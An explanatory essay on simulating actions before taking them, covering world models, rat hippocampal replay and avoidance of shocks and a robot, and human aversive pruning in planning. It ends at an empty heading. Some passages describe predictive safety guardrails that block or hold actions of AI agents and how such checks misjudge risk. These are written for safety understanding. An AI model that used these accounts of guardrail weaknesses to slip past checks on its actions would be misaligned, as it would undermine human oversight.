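# Simulating Actions to Avoid Harm, and What Human Forecasting Errors Predict About AI

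## Simulating an action before taking it

Prospection is the act of imagining possible futures and evaluating them. For example, a driver who has never been in a collision can avoid one by imagining a lorry coming around a bend and deciding not to overtake. Engineers now build a similar ability into robots and into software agents (programs that carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer). This ability relies on a world model, a learned system that predicts how the environment will change after a given action. A simulation check is a safety procedure that blocks or changes an action if its predicted consequences look harmful.

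Simulating an action before taking it prevents harm only to the extent that the prediction is accurate. Psychologists have spent decades recording errors in human predictions. For example, people underestimate how long their own work will take and overestimate how long a disappointment will hurt. Engineers can use this record to decide where to look for faults in a simulation check if machines make the same errors, but otherwise they could end up looking in the wrong places.

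Many ways of avoiding harm do not require a forecast. A reflex pulls a hand off a hot pan before the person has time to think. A fixed rule, such as a ban on deleting files outside one folder, works only in the cases its author foresaw. Trial and error requires someone to be harmed at least once. Many such trials produce a habit, which is a response triggered by a situation regardless of what the response would now cause.

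*Towers and Trees* (Godfrey-Smith, 2018) describes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's tower, which ranks creatures by how they adapt. Darwinian creatures adapt only through mutation and natural selection. Skinnerian creatures also learn by trial and error within a lifetime. Popperian creatures, higher up, can test an option without performing it. This is a clear advantage when a single error can be fatal, because an animal that dies cannot learn from its mistake. *From Focused Thought to Reveries* (Balkenius, Tjøstheim and colleagues, 2018), a paper on robot memory, argues for giving a machine an inner world on the same grounds, since trial and error can be inefficient and dangerous.

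*Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) describes an experiment in which two groups of thirsty rats learned to press a lever, one for water and the other for a sodium solution, at a time when neither group needed salt. Experimenters later deprived the rats of salt and let them press the lever, which now delivered nothing. The rats that had worked for the sodium solution pressed more. Pressing had never before relieved a lack of salt, so these rats must have drawn on some record of what the lever produced, not just on habit. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of how systems learn to choose rewarding actions, call control by such knowledge model-based and control by habit model-free. Model-based control adjusts when needs or circumstances change, but it is slower and takes far more computation than model-free control.

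Designers of software safeguards face a similar choice between reacting and predicting. A reactive guardrail checks one action at a time, so it is poorly suited to catching actions that are harmless on their own and dangerous only because of what they lead to. *SafePred* (2026) proposes a predictive guardrail for agents that operate computers, arguing that information about future states helps it recognise long-term risks.

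### Origins of the idea

The psychologist Kenneth Craik gave the idea its classic statement in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), where he proposed that thought uses a "small-scale model" of the world and of the organism's own possible actions. An engineer can work out in thought whether a bridge will bear a train, without building a series of bridges and sending a train over each. Craik suggested that animals do the same in a more restricted way when they represent a danger before it comes and so avoid it without "repeated bitter experience". He meant "model" literally. His example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but combines oscillations as the tide does. He also noted that a model is bound to break down somewhere because it differs from the thing it imitates.

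Edward Tolman, an American psychologist of the same period, came to a similar view from watching rats in mazes. He argued that a rat learns a map of the maze, while the prevailing theory held that it only strengthens connections between stimuli and responses. Evidence for his view included rats that had wandered through a maze without any reward and later learned the way to food faster than newcomers did. Tolman also thought that a rat turning its head from side to side at a junction was sampling the outcome of each path in advance. *The hippocampus and exploration* develops this idea, treating the sampling as a search through memory.

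In computing, Richard Sutton's Dyna, a design from around 1990, combined the two kinds of learning. A Dyna agent acts, learns from the result, updates a model of its environment, and then practises on further steps that the model generates. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this practice a planning update, meaning a change to the agent's policy or value estimates made using the learned model instead of the environment.

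The same survey credits Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) with first making this work at scale from raw images. It traces their design back to one that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1990. They used a scenario from VizDoom, a research version of the shooting game Doom, in which the player must dodge fireballs. A program first played 10,000 games, taking random actions. One neural network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and another learned to use those numbers and the player's action to predict the next set of numbers and whether the player would die. A small controller then trained entirely inside these predictions, which the paper calls a dream. In the real game, the controller survived about 1,100 time steps on average, above the 750 that count as solving the task.

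The controller had learned to dodge fireballs without meeting a real one. The process still involved harm, because the model had learned to predict death from recordings in which the random player died often. An agent can avoid an experience by predicting it, but the model it uses has to be learned from someone's experience.

### The procedure in five steps

A simulation check, or a cautious person, goes through roughly this sequence:

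1. Propose one or more candidate actions.
2. Predict the results of each.
3. Score the predicted results for harm.
4. Choose an action with an acceptable score, or defer.
5. Compare the prediction with what happened, and correct the model.

The prediction step has a standard mathematical form. Let *s* be the present state of the environment, *a* an action and *s′* the state that follows. The environment has a true distribution over next states, *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*), which is the probability of *s′* given *s* and *a*. A world model is a learned distribution *M*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) that approximates it. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that in practice the agent rarely sees the whole state, so the model works from an internal summary of past observations and actions. That summary can contain everything the task requires but omit a fact needed to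 tell a safe action from an unsafe one.

A rollout is one predicted sequence of future states. The model predicts the next state from the present state and an action, then repeats the process with the predicted state and the following action. The number of steps, *H*, is the horizon. The horizon can also be a length of time, but step counts don't reliably convert to time. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) uses horizons of up to six recorded actions on one benchmark and three on another, and notes that these counts do not represent a common duration. Longer rollouts can cover later harms, but errors can accumulate because each step builds on the one before.

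*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple formula for the scoring step. The predicted probability that an action causes harm is the sum, over all possible next states *s′*, of *M*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × *h*(*s′*), where *h*(*s′*) is the probability that *s′* counts as harmful. Over a longer horizon, one can run many rollouts and count the share that contain a harmful state. The result can be wrong because *M* predicts the wrong future, or because *h* assigns the wrong harm probability to a future that *M* predicted correctly.

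A check on a proposed action can have more than two outcomes. *DreamGuard* (2026), a guardrail for software agents, can pass an action, block it, or hold it when the evidence is weak or risk has built up over several steps. Holding is unsafe when delay is itself dangerous, as it would be for a car in the middle of a junction. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) therefore calls for a conservative default action when the proposed one appears too risky.

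The comparison step gives the agent feedback only on the actions it allows. A blocked action never happens, so the agent can't find out that the check was wrong to block it. If the model underestimates the danger of an action and the check allows it, the agent learns of the error through an accident and is back to trial and error.

### A worked example

Suppose a warehouse robot simulates each action before taking it and blocks any action with a predicted probability of harm above 1%. It considers a short cut through a loading bay, where the true probability of a collision is 5%. Its world model underestimates the probability of harm tenfold and predicts 0.5%, so the robot takes the short cut.

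If the robot does this a hundred times under the same conditions, the expected number of collisions is five, and the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. The model's own figure would put that probability at about 39%. A fourfold underestimate would have been harmless here, because the model would have predicted 1.25% and the check would have blocked the action. A model that overestimated harm tenfold would turn a true risk of 0.2% into a predicted 2%, and the robot would take a longer route for little reason.

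A system can underestimate a risk tenfold even when the correct theory is among those it considers. Bengio and colleagues compare the competing theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. If nine of ten equally credible members put the risk of the short cut at zero and the tenth, who is right, puts it at 5%, the average is 0.5% and the check allows the action. As a remedy, Bengio and colleagues study using a plausible but cautious theory, chosen by weighing each theory's credibility together with the harm it predicts. Here that is the tenth member's theory, and the check blocks the action. They prove that, given enough independent data and a true theory that had some credibility at the outset, the cautious theory's estimate will be at least as high as the true risk. The proof doesn't establish how much data is enough, and relying on the most cautious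 plausible theory will also block many harmless actions.

A cruder remedy is to lower the limit. If the model underestimated every risk tenfold, a limit of 0.1% would restore the intended 1%. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* sets its threshold conservatively to allow for estimation error. It treats the remaining risk over a whole deployment separately, which matters for a robot that takes the same short cut every day. Lowering the limit helps much less when the model systematically misses a class of consequences. For example, a model that gives the collision a probability of zero will approve the short cut at any limit.

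### When a machine shares a human error

A machine shares a human error if its error runs in the same direction and there is evidence that the two errors have the same cause. Here, "same cause" means the same kind of fault at the same step of the procedure, so that whatever increases or reduces the error in people does the same in the machine. The hardware need not match, since brains and neural networks differ in almost every physical detail.

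A forecast of harm can only err by being too high or too low, so a machine with an unrelated fault may well err in the same direction as people by chance. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a machine shares a given human error. If unrelated faults are equally likely to point either way, a match in direction should raise that estimate only to about 18%. If nine in ten unrelated faults lean towards optimism, as the human error does, the estimate should rise only to about 11%. The second assumption may be closer to the truth for machines that plan, because a planner tends to choose actions whose results its model wrongly predicts to be good.

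Ha and Schmidhuber's model made an error that resembles what one might call wishful thinking in a person. The model had a setting, called temperature, that controlled how random its predictions were. At a very low temperature, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the controller did. A controller trained in this simulation survived 2,086 of a possible 2,100 time steps there, but only 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than the 210 that random play achieved. The error occurred because the model's predictions had collapsed onto the most likely continuation, in which no fireball appears. It wasn't wishful thinking, since the model had learned from recordings of random play before the controller's training began and was not rewarded for survival. More randomness fixed the problem. At a temperature of 1.15, the controller averaged 1,092 steps in the real game, more than the 918 it averaged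 in the simulation.

Animal psychologists faced the same difficulty long ago. Behaviour alone doesn't show whether a rat presses a lever out of habit or because it wants the food. Experimenters therefore intervene by spoiling the food, then watch the rat at a lever that no longer delivers anything. Dolan and Dayan explain that a goal-directed rat presses less, while a habitual one carries on.

Machines have, if anything, more places where a fault can go unnoticed. Wang and colleagues imagine a robot approaching an obstacle it can no longer see. Its memory loses the obstacle, its model predicts a clear path, its planner picks that path, and a delay in execution leaves too little time to stop. An observer would see only overconfidence, even though several parts of the system contributed to the failure.

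Interventions like those with the rats and levers are possible here too. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave video-generating models pairs of nearly identical images with opposite futures, such as a box resting just short of its tipping point on a table edge or just past it. The best model got both futures right for 18.3% of pairs, below the 25% expected from guessing. It might have misread the image, misjudged the physics or failed to draw the result. When the researchers put the correct outcome in the prompt, the score rose to 73.7%, so an inability to draw explains only part of the failure. A separate program that measured the images came close to the true tipping point, so the images contained the necessary information, but this doesn't show exactly where the video models lose it. Concluding that people share the fault would require a matching experiment to test whether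 people who misjudge the box are wrong about its position or about what happens next.

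## Rats that represent a danger before turning back

By recording from a rat's brain while the rat decides whether to approach a danger, experimenters can estimate which place its brain cells are representing, which is not always where the rat is standing. In several experiments, rats represented a spot where they had earlier met a shock or an attack, then turned back before reaching it. The recordings alone don't show that the representation made the rats turn, though this looks like prospection preventing harm.

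### Reading a position from brain cells

The recordings come from the hippocampus, a part of the brain that rats and people need to form memories of places and events. Many of its neurons are place cells, which each fire mainly when the animal is in one part of its surroundings, called the cell's place field.

Decoding means working backwards from the firing to a position. Experimenters first measure how strongly each cell fires at each point on a track, which gives them a tuning curve for that cell. They then take a brief stretch of firing and apply Bayes' rule, where *x* is a position:

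*P*(*x* | firing) ∝ *P*(firing | *x*) × *P*(*x*)

The tuning curves give *P*(firing | *x*), the probability of that firing if the rat were at *x*. If a rat sits in its nest while cells with fields at the far end of the track fire, the decoder assigns most of the probability to the far end. The decoded position depends on both the firing and the tuning curves, so it can change if the curves change.

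When a rat moves, its hippocampus shows a rhythm called theta, at 6 to 10 cycles a second. Calvin, Erickson and colleagues (2025), in *Dorsal hippocampus represents locations to avoid as well as locations to approach*, explain that cells reflect the animal's present position in one half of each cycle and its possible future paths in the other. When the rat rests or eats, theta gives way to irregular activity with occasional sharp-wave ripples, which are bursts of very fast oscillation lasting around a tenth of a second. During a ripple, place cells often fire in the order of a path along the track, compressed into that time. Researchers call this replay, although the name is slightly misleading. Pfeiffer (2018), in *The content of hippocampal "replay"*, notes that the sequence can run forwards or backwards, combine separate experiences into a new path, and represent an environment the animal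 is not in.

### Hesitation at a junction

Long before anyone could decode a place cell, psychologists noticed that rats turn their heads at junctions, which may be an outward sign of prospection. They call this behavior vicarious trial and error, and Tolman interpreted it as looking ahead.

*The hippocampus and exploration* summarises three phases that Tolman described. At first the rat chooses at random and doesn't look back and forth. As its choices improve, it looks back and forth often, and once it has mastered the task, it stops. It can start again if the rules change.

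In *Deliberation and Procedural Automation on a Two-Step Task for Rats* (Hasz and Redish, 2018), rats made two choices on each trial. Head-turning at the first choice point similarly decreased as a rat kept making the same choice. (The original abstract had "increased", which was corrected in a corrigendum.) At the second choice point, head-turning increased only after the first choice had led somewhere unexpected.

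Place cell activity changes in a similar way as rats learn. Pezzulo, Cartoni and colleagues (2016), in *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error*, describe "forward sweeps", in which place cells represent positions further along the arms of the maze while the rat stands at the junction. The sweeps arise early in learning and disappear as the choice becomes a habit. Rats therefore seem to look ahead mostly while they are still learning or after a surprise. Designers of artificial agents must also decide when a simulation is worth running.

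Hippocampal damage disturbs this pattern. Bett, Allison and colleagues (2012), in *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making*, tested rats on a task in which the reward's location kept changing. Intact rats turned their heads more before they had found the reward than on later trials. Rats with hippocampal lesions did not show this difference, and they chose less accurately. But the lesions removed the whole hippocampus, so the rats may have chosen less accurately because they couldn't remember where the food had been, rather than because they couldn't look ahead.

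### Stopping short of a shock

In *Hippocampal awake replay in fear memory retrieval*, Wu and colleagues (2017) studied avoidance on a straight track with one dark half and one light half. The rats first explored the whole track freely and strongly preferred the dark half. They then received two mild footshocks in a zone at the dark end. When the experimenters put them back in the light half, the rats tended to stay there. They often stopped at the boundary between light and dark and turned round, and just before turning, their place cells replayed the path from where they stood into the shock zone.

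This sequence closely resembles a simulation check. The rat has a possible action, carrying on into the dark. Its hippocampus represents where that action leads, and the rat rejects the action. A replay of only the rat's recent behaviour would have covered the light half, where the rat was now spending its time.

### A robot guarding food

Calvin and colleagues gave six rats a stronger reason to go on. The rats earned their whole day's food in one hour by running between a feeder in a nest and another at the far end of a track. In most sessions, they had to pass a robot with pincer-like jaws and a scorpion-like tail to reach the far feeder.

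The experiment had eight sessions. The robot was absent for the first two and present but silent and still for the next two. In the last four it could attack, but only after the first fifteen laps of each session. On every later lap, there was a one-in-five chance that the robot would screech and surge forward when the rat crossed an unmarked line on the track on its way out.

After the attacks began, the rats lingered in the nest, paused on the way out, and sometimes turned back although the robot hadn't moved. They ran fewer laps in the first two attack sessions, so they earned less food. By the last two sessions their lap counts had largely recovered, even though the chance of an attack was the same. They still paused more often than before the attacks.

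The recordings from these unprovoked retreats are the closest match to Wu's result. Calvin and colleagues examined the half second before a rat's head began to turn. In the half of the theta cycle when the cells normally represent the path ahead, they represented the robot and the attack line more than on other passes through the same position in the same direction. The cells still represented both prominently after the rat had begun to turn for home, when the robot and the line were behind it. When a rat only paused, its cells represented the robot and the feeder beyond it. Calvin and colleagues suggest that the extra representation of the food may distinguish a pause from a retreat.

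The rats had usually stopped moving forward before their heads began to turn. The representation of the robot came before the turn, but it may have come after whatever made the rats stop, so it may not explain why they stopped.

The activity during hesitation in the nest is harder to interpret. After an attack, bursts of firing in the nest decoded to the robot's position more than in sessions without attacks. Different cells might have been joining the bursts, or the same cells might have begun to represent a different place. To find out which, Calvin and colleagues took bursts from before and after each session's first attack and decoded both sets twice, once with tuning curves from before the attack and once with curves from after it. The increase appeared only with the later curves, which produced it even in bursts from before the attack. The number of bursts did not clearly rise either.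 The attack had changed the rats' map of the track, and had not made them recall the robot's location on the old map more often.

Calvin and colleagues see a possible mechanism for worry here. If more cells have fields near the robot, even random bursts will represent the robot more often. But on the first day of attacks, bursts from before the attack can't have been worry about it, and the later curves make those bursts appear to represent the robot too. The nest recordings are therefore weak evidence that a hesitating rat was considering the chance of an attack.

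After the first attack, new place fields appeared at the robot's location and along the final approach to it. In earlier experiments on fear, new fields had appeared where the animal was when it received a shock. These rats were standing elsewhere when the robot lunged, so they seem to have associated the attack with its source. *Hippocampal place cell remapping occurs with memory storage of aversive experiences* (2023) found that in 14 rats, footshocks on a short path to food rearranged place fields without moving them towards or away from the shocked spot. One possible reason for the difference is that a footshock has no visible source. Another is that the study compared maps from before the rats learned to avoid the path with maps from after they had stopped avoiding it.

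### What an anti-anxiety drug changed

Calvin and colleagues also gave five other rats diazepam, a common anti-anxiety drug, before some attack sessions and an inactive solution before others. On diazepam, the rats ran more laps, turned back less and paused less. The drug also sharply reduced ripples, slowed theta from about 8 to 6 cycles a second, and lengthened the half of the theta cycle that usually represents the path ahead. Calvin and colleagues suggest that diazepam may relieve anxiety partly by interfering with the brain's ability to represent a threat.

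Several details count against a simple version of that idea. The electrodes in these five rats could not pick out single cells, so nobody knows whether the drug changed how often the rats represented the robot. Diazepam reduced turning back and pausing even on the way home, when no attack was possible. It did not change the rise in hesitation after an attack. Ripples occur mainly during such hesitation, so if they kept the rats in the nest, a drug that suppresses them should have brought the rats out sooner.

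*Hippocampal reactivation of aversive experience enables safety learning and slow-breathing state* (2025) found that mice entered a calm, slow-breathing state of recovery after they had escaped a threat and found a safe place. Suppressing ripples prevented this state, but diazepam promoted it even though it also suppressed ripples. Diazepam must therefore calm the mice through something other than the loss of ripples.

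### People choosing between untried paths

In *Model-based aversive learning in humans is supported by preferential task state reactivation*, Wise, Liu and colleagues (2021) looked for similar activity in 28 people using magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. Participants learned four routes through a set of 14 pictures. Two routes ended at one picture and two at another, and each end picture carried a changing risk of electric shock.

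On most trials, participants chose between two of the routes and saw whether their choice led to a shock. On the other 28% of trials, they chose between the other two routes. They never saw the outcomes of these choices, but they knew that any shocks would come at the end of the task. To choose well on these trials, they had to work out that one of these routes led to the same end picture as one of the first two.

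Wise and colleagues trained a program to recognise the brain's response to each picture, then applied it to the six seconds in which participants planned their choice. Across all participants, brain activity favoured neither end picture. But on the trials with hidden outcomes, people who relied more on their knowledge of the routes showed stronger signs of the end picture they were about to choose. This evidence is tentative because the difference between these trials and the ordinary ones was not statistically significant. People who used this knowledge more also tended to receive fewer shocks, but this correlation could be due to chance (*r* = −0.32, *P* = 0.09).

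Unlike the rats, which represented the place they were about to avoid, the people represented the one they were about to pick. Wise and colleagues point out that their participants were planning deliberately, whereas Wu's rats were moving freely and reacting to a threat. A person can avoid harm by picturing either the safe destination or the dangerous one. The participants may also have already decided and simply been thinking about their choice. The task can't separate these explanations, because people nearly always chose the option they thought safer.

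### Whether the representation causes the avoidance

Decoding these recordings recovers only a position. In the five-step procedure for a simulation check, the recordings are evidence that the rat represents where an action leads. They don't show that it scores the result as dangerous, or that the score determines what it does. Other parts of the brain may do the scoring. The amygdala, for example, has a large role in fear and is also involved in how rats behave in versions of the robot task.

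Researchers also disagree about what replay is for. Pfeiffer's review explains that early researchers found replay in sleeping animals and thought it stored memories. Later work on waking animals suggested that replay retrieves memories to guide the next action. It might also have no function and simply be a by-product of the network's existing connections.

Replay may be a form of retrieval, in which case Wu's rats stopped at the boundary because it reminded them of the shock. But if replay is a form of learning, earlier replays may have already taught them to avoid the boundary. Suppose a rat learns how bad each position is partly from how bad the next one is. A single shock teaches it only about the last step before the shock zone. Replaying the path spreads the bad value back, position by position, until the boundary becomes unpleasant. The rat can then turn back out of habit, without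 predicting the shock. Sutton's Dyna similarly uses imagined steps to improve later choices.

*A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* (2023) applies this idea to Wu's experiment. The simulated track had 20 positions, two of which delivered shocks. After one shock, the simulated rat generated 20 replays of ten steps each. Some replays entered the shock zone only because the rat had spent so much time in the dark half before the shock, and these replays taught it to stay away. *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays* (2023) also reproduced the avoidance, with a network of simulated neurons that learned from replay. These models show that learning is a possible explanation for Wu's findings, but they don't confirm it.

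The two accounts predict different results if experimenters block replay. If the rat needs replay to recall the danger when it chooses, blocking ripples while it is awake should make it walk into the shock zone. If replay helps store the memory, blocking ripples after the shock should impair avoidance more.

*Differential roles of wake and sleep hippocampal ripples in aversive memory*, a 2026 conference abstract, reports an experiment in which mice learned that one arm of a U-shaped maze gave footshocks. A computer detected ripples as they began and cut them off. Blocking ripples while the mice were awake did not affect their avoidance of the shock arm, but blocking them during sleep after learning markedly impaired it. This suggests that ripples help to store the memory rather than to retrieve it at the moment of choice, although the abstract gives no group sizes or effect sizes.

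Experiments with food rewards support the same conclusion. In *Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations*, Deceuninck and Kloosterman (2024) disrupted waking ripples in rats that had to keep learning new locations, and the rats performed as well as before. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* (2023) used a drug to silence much of the hippocampus during a task in which earlier researchers had seen replay of the path a rat was about to take. The drug only minimally impaired the rats' ability to take new routes to a goal that stayed in one place. The same dose severely impaired performance on a different memory task, so the drug was working.

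Waking replay therefore seems unnecessary for avoiding a known shock, at least in a simple maze. An animal might still use replay when it is available and rely on habit when it isn't. The retreats from the robot remain untested because they took place during theta activity, which blocking ripples leaves largely unchanged. A direct test would require disrupting the forward-looking half of the theta cycle just as a rat approached the robot and counting how often it turned back.

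### Dangers the animals had already met

Every rat whose brain represented a danger in these experiments had already experienced that danger. Wu's rats had felt the shocks, and Calvin's had seen the robot lunge. Their brains may have been predicting that a known event would happen again at a known place, which is much easier than foreseeing a new kind of harm.

Calvin's two sessions with the motionless robot give some idea of how rats respond to a danger they have not yet experienced. The robot, a large object with jaws, stood beside their route to food, but the rats ran as many laps as they had without it and paused slightly less often. Their place fields did not shift towards the robot until it attacked. At first, Wu's rats likewise strongly preferred the half of the track where they would later be shocked.

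The people in Wise's experiment went a step beyond their experience, since they chose between routes whose outcomes they had never seen. But they already knew about the shocks and had learned from other trials how risky each end picture was, so they only had to infer which route led to which picture.

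## People who stop planning when they reach a large loss

In aversive pruning, a person stops evaluating a course of action as soon as they foresee a large loss, without considering what would follow. This saves effort and helps people avoid many harms, but it can make them miss later gains that would have outweighed the loss.

### The cost of looking ahead

Planners have to leave most futures unexamined because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) explains that *K* options at each of *N* steps give *K*ᴺ sequences. Two options at each of eight steps give 2⁸ = 256. In chess, with about 30 possible moves each turn, looking four moves ahead means considering about 810,000 sequences.

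A planner can sometimes skip possibilities without risking a worse choice. For example, Deep Blue, the computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov, used alpha-beta pruning, which stops evaluating a move once one possible reply proves it worse than a move already examined. A person planning alone could similarly drop a route only if its best possible continuation would still leave it worse than a route already found. But this requires knowing how good the continuation could be, and Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, point out that such information is rarely available. Aversive pruning doesn't need this information, but it may discard the best route.

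### Six boxes and a large loss

Huys and colleagues suspected that people prune by reflex. Psychologists call such a reflex Pavlovian, and it persists even when it does no good. For example, pigeons keep pecking at a light that predicts food even if every peck cancels the food. If pruning is such a reflex, people should keep doing it when it costs them money.

In the experiment, 46 volunteers saw six boxes on a screen. Two keys led from each box to two other boxes. The volunteers first memorised these connections, and could start the main task only after reaching a target box in nine out of ten attempts. Each move then gained or lost them a fixed number of pence. In each round, the computer placed the volunteer in a random box and asked for a sequence of two to eight moves that would earn as much as possible. In half of the rounds, volunteers had to enter the last two to four moves together,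 without seeing any results in between, so they had to plan.

Most moves gained or lost 20 pence, and the large gain was 140 pence. Only the large loss differed between groups. It was 140 pence for 15 people, 100 for 16 and 70 for the other 15.

Suppose a volunteer starts in state 3 with three moves to make. The route through states 6, 1 and 2 begins with the large loss, followed by a loss of 20 pence and a gain of 140. The best route that avoids the large loss goes through states 4 and 2 and back to 3, for −20 + 20 − 20 = −20. If the large loss is 140, both routes total −20, so avoiding it costs nothing. If it is 70, the first route totals +50, so avoiding it costs the volunteer 70 pence.

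Volunteers in the 140 group reliably took the route that avoided the loss. Those in the 70 group tended to accept the loss and collect the gain, which seems to be evidence against a reflex. But when the same three-move problem came at the end of a five-move problem that started in state 1, people in the 70 group tended to avoid the loss and so missed the gain.

### Inferring where people stopped

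Planning can't be observed directly, so Huys and colleagues compared mathematical models of how the volunteers might have made their choices. In the simplest model, volunteers evaluated every sequence to its end. This model matched 77% of their actual choices, compared with 50% for guessing. A model based purely on habit did much worse than the planning models.

In the next model, people stop planning with a fixed probability at each step and count the rest of the sequence as zero. This represents a general reluctance to look far ahead, and it fitted the choices better. A third model used one stopping probability after large losses and another after all other moves, and it fitted better still, even after a penalty for the extra parameter. In the final version of this model, the estimated probability of stopping was higher after large losses than after other moves for 40 of the 46 volunteers.

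That version also included a learned attraction to states that had paid well before, and it matched 91% of choices. State 1 leads to the large gain, but reaching it from state 6 costs 20 pence. When volunteers in state 6 had at least two moves left, they went to state 1 more than 90% of the time, which was sensible. With only one move left, they could no longer collect the gain and should have gone to state 3 for 20 pence, but they still went to state 1 about 40% of the time.

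The probability of stopping after a large loss did not differ detectably between the three groups, even though the 70 group lost the most by pruning. This is the main evidence that pruning is a reflex. But each group had only 15 or 16 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

The same reflex can produce different choices in the three groups. Suppose, for simplicity, that a planner stops planning with probability *q* after a large loss of size *L* and never stops anywhere else. In the three-move problem, the two moves after the loss are worth −20 + 140 = 120 in total. The planner values the route through the loss at −*L* + (1 − *q*) × 120 and compares this with −20 for the other route.

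| Large loss | True total of the route through it | Best total without it | Value of *q* above which the planner avoids the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | −20 | −20 | 0% |
| 100 | +20 | −20 | 33% |
| 70 | +50 | −20 | 58% |

A planner with a *q* of 45% would avoid a loss of 100 or 140 but accept a loss of 70. An observer might conclude that the planner prunes less when pruning would lead to a worse choice, even though *q* is the same for all three losses. Huys and colleagues also found that fixed stopping probabilities could reproduce the greater avoidance of losses that come later in a sequence, although this depends on the gains and losses in the task.

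### Pruning or loss aversion

People might also avoid these routes because of loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. For example, a route might lose 20, lose 100 and then gain 140, for a total of +20. Someone who stops planning at the large loss never counts the gain and values the route at −120. A loss-averse person who considers the whole route would also value it at −120 if they treated the loss of 100 as a loss of 240.

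Comparing several routes can distinguish pruning from loss aversion, which a single route can't do. If the large loss comes on the last move, pruning makes no difference because there are no later moves to ignore, but loss aversion still makes the route look worse.

Huys and colleagues fitted models in which each size of gain and loss could have its own weight. Loss aversion without pruning explained the choices poorly, and adding pruning improved the fit. Adding the separate weights to the best pruning model did not improve it enough to justify the extra parameters. The volunteers seemed to weigh the large loss about 1.4 times as heavily as an equal gain, but this did not explain the pruning.

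### Reflex or saving of effort

A planner with no special reaction to losses might also prune after them because its effort is limited. Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019) designed such an algorithm in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*. For each route, it adds the gains and losses predicted so far to a rough estimate of the rest, based on past experience. It then estimates the expected gain from looking one step further along that route, given that the new information might change its choice. If that gain is too small to justify the extra computation, it stops.

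A large loss puts a route far behind the best alternative, so looking further along that route is unlikely to change the choice. In simulations of the six-state task, the algorithm pruned routes more often when the loss was larger and less often when it could examine more steps. It also reproduced the main patterns in the volunteers' choices, although it had no parameter for stopping at losses.

Sezener and colleagues predict that people will look past a small loss more often than a large one, whereas a fixed reflex should be equally likely to stop their planning at either. The volunteers' choices don't distinguish between these two accounts, because a fixed reflex also makes people accept smaller losses more often, as the table shows. To do so, an experiment would need to record which future steps people consider.

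The simulated planner did better than people on two-move problems, which have only four possible sequences. Even on these short problems, people in the 140 group seldom chose the best sequence that contained a large loss. The reflex could explain this, but they always had an equally good sequence without the loss and may simply have preferred that one.

### Later studies

*Interplay of Approximate Planning Strategies* (Huys, Lally et al., 2015) again found that people reflexively stopped considering a plan when it reached a large loss, and did worse as a result. *How to divide and conquer the world one step at a time* (Daniel et al., 2015), a commentary on that work, explains that participants planned three to five moves in a task where three moves lost 70 and one gained 140. Participants also broke long problems into shorter ones and reused earlier solutions. Someone might therefore miss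 a gain because they repeated an old plan, rather than because they stopped at a loss.

Faulkner, Huys and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of 'pruning' during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals*, gave the task to 30 people with depression who were not taking antidepressants and 31 healthy people. Both groups pruned after large losses. The healthy group's estimated probability of stopping was about 60%, slightly higher than in the 2012 experiment.

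Other results from the 2012 experiment were not replicated. In that experiment, healthy volunteers pruned more if they had more symptoms of depression, though these symptoms were mild. The researchers theorized that people prone to depression rely heavily on pruning to keep unpleasant thoughts away, and lose this protection when they become depressed. Faulkner and colleagues therefore expected depressed people to prune less than healthy people, but the two groups pruned about equally. The data were nearly four times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. Pruning was also unrelated to how severe the depressed participants' symptoms were. Most of them had mild or moderate depression, so the result may not apply to severe cases.

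The learned attraction to places that had been rewarding no longer improved the model enough to justify including it. People also did not show loss aversion. Once the model allowed for pruning, they gave the large gain about three times as much weight as the large loss. A model without pruning estimated a stronger reaction to the loss and a weaker one to the gain, so some of what looks like loss aversion in this task may be pruning. Faulkner and colleagues caution that the task does not cleanly separate pruning from a taste for risk.

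Their experiment used only the 140-pence loss, for which pruning never reduces earnings. It therefore confirms that people prune, but does not test whether they keep pruning when it costs them money. The evidence that they do comes from the 2012 and 2015 experiments, which share several authors.

### What lies beyond the loss

In the three-move problem with a loss of 140, pruning removes 6 of the 14 moves that a full search would examine, and the planner earns just as much. Pruning can also save effort for anyone avoiding danger. A driver who imagines a collision can reject the manoeuvre without working out how long the repairs would take.

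Someone who stops planning at a large loss is in effect valuing everything after it at zero, which makes them too cautious if a large benefit follows. For example, someone considering an operation may imagine the painful recovery but not the years of better health after it. Refusing the operation brings no immediate loss, so it seems harmless unless the person looks far enough ahead to see the illness getting worse.

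Aversive pruning can lead to more harm as well as missed benefits, because the planner overlooks any losses that follow the first large one. Suppose one route loses 100 and then nothing more, while another loses 70 and then a further 140. A planner that stops at the first large loss on each route compares −100 with −70 and chooses the second route, which loses 210 in total.

A simulation check can reasonably stop at the first serious harm as long as at least one harmless option remains. Some planning algorithms discard any rollout that contains a predicted violation. But if a car's brakes fail and every available path ends in a collision, the planner has to compare the harms, so it has to simulate what follows the first impact on each path.

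### Evidence from AI planners

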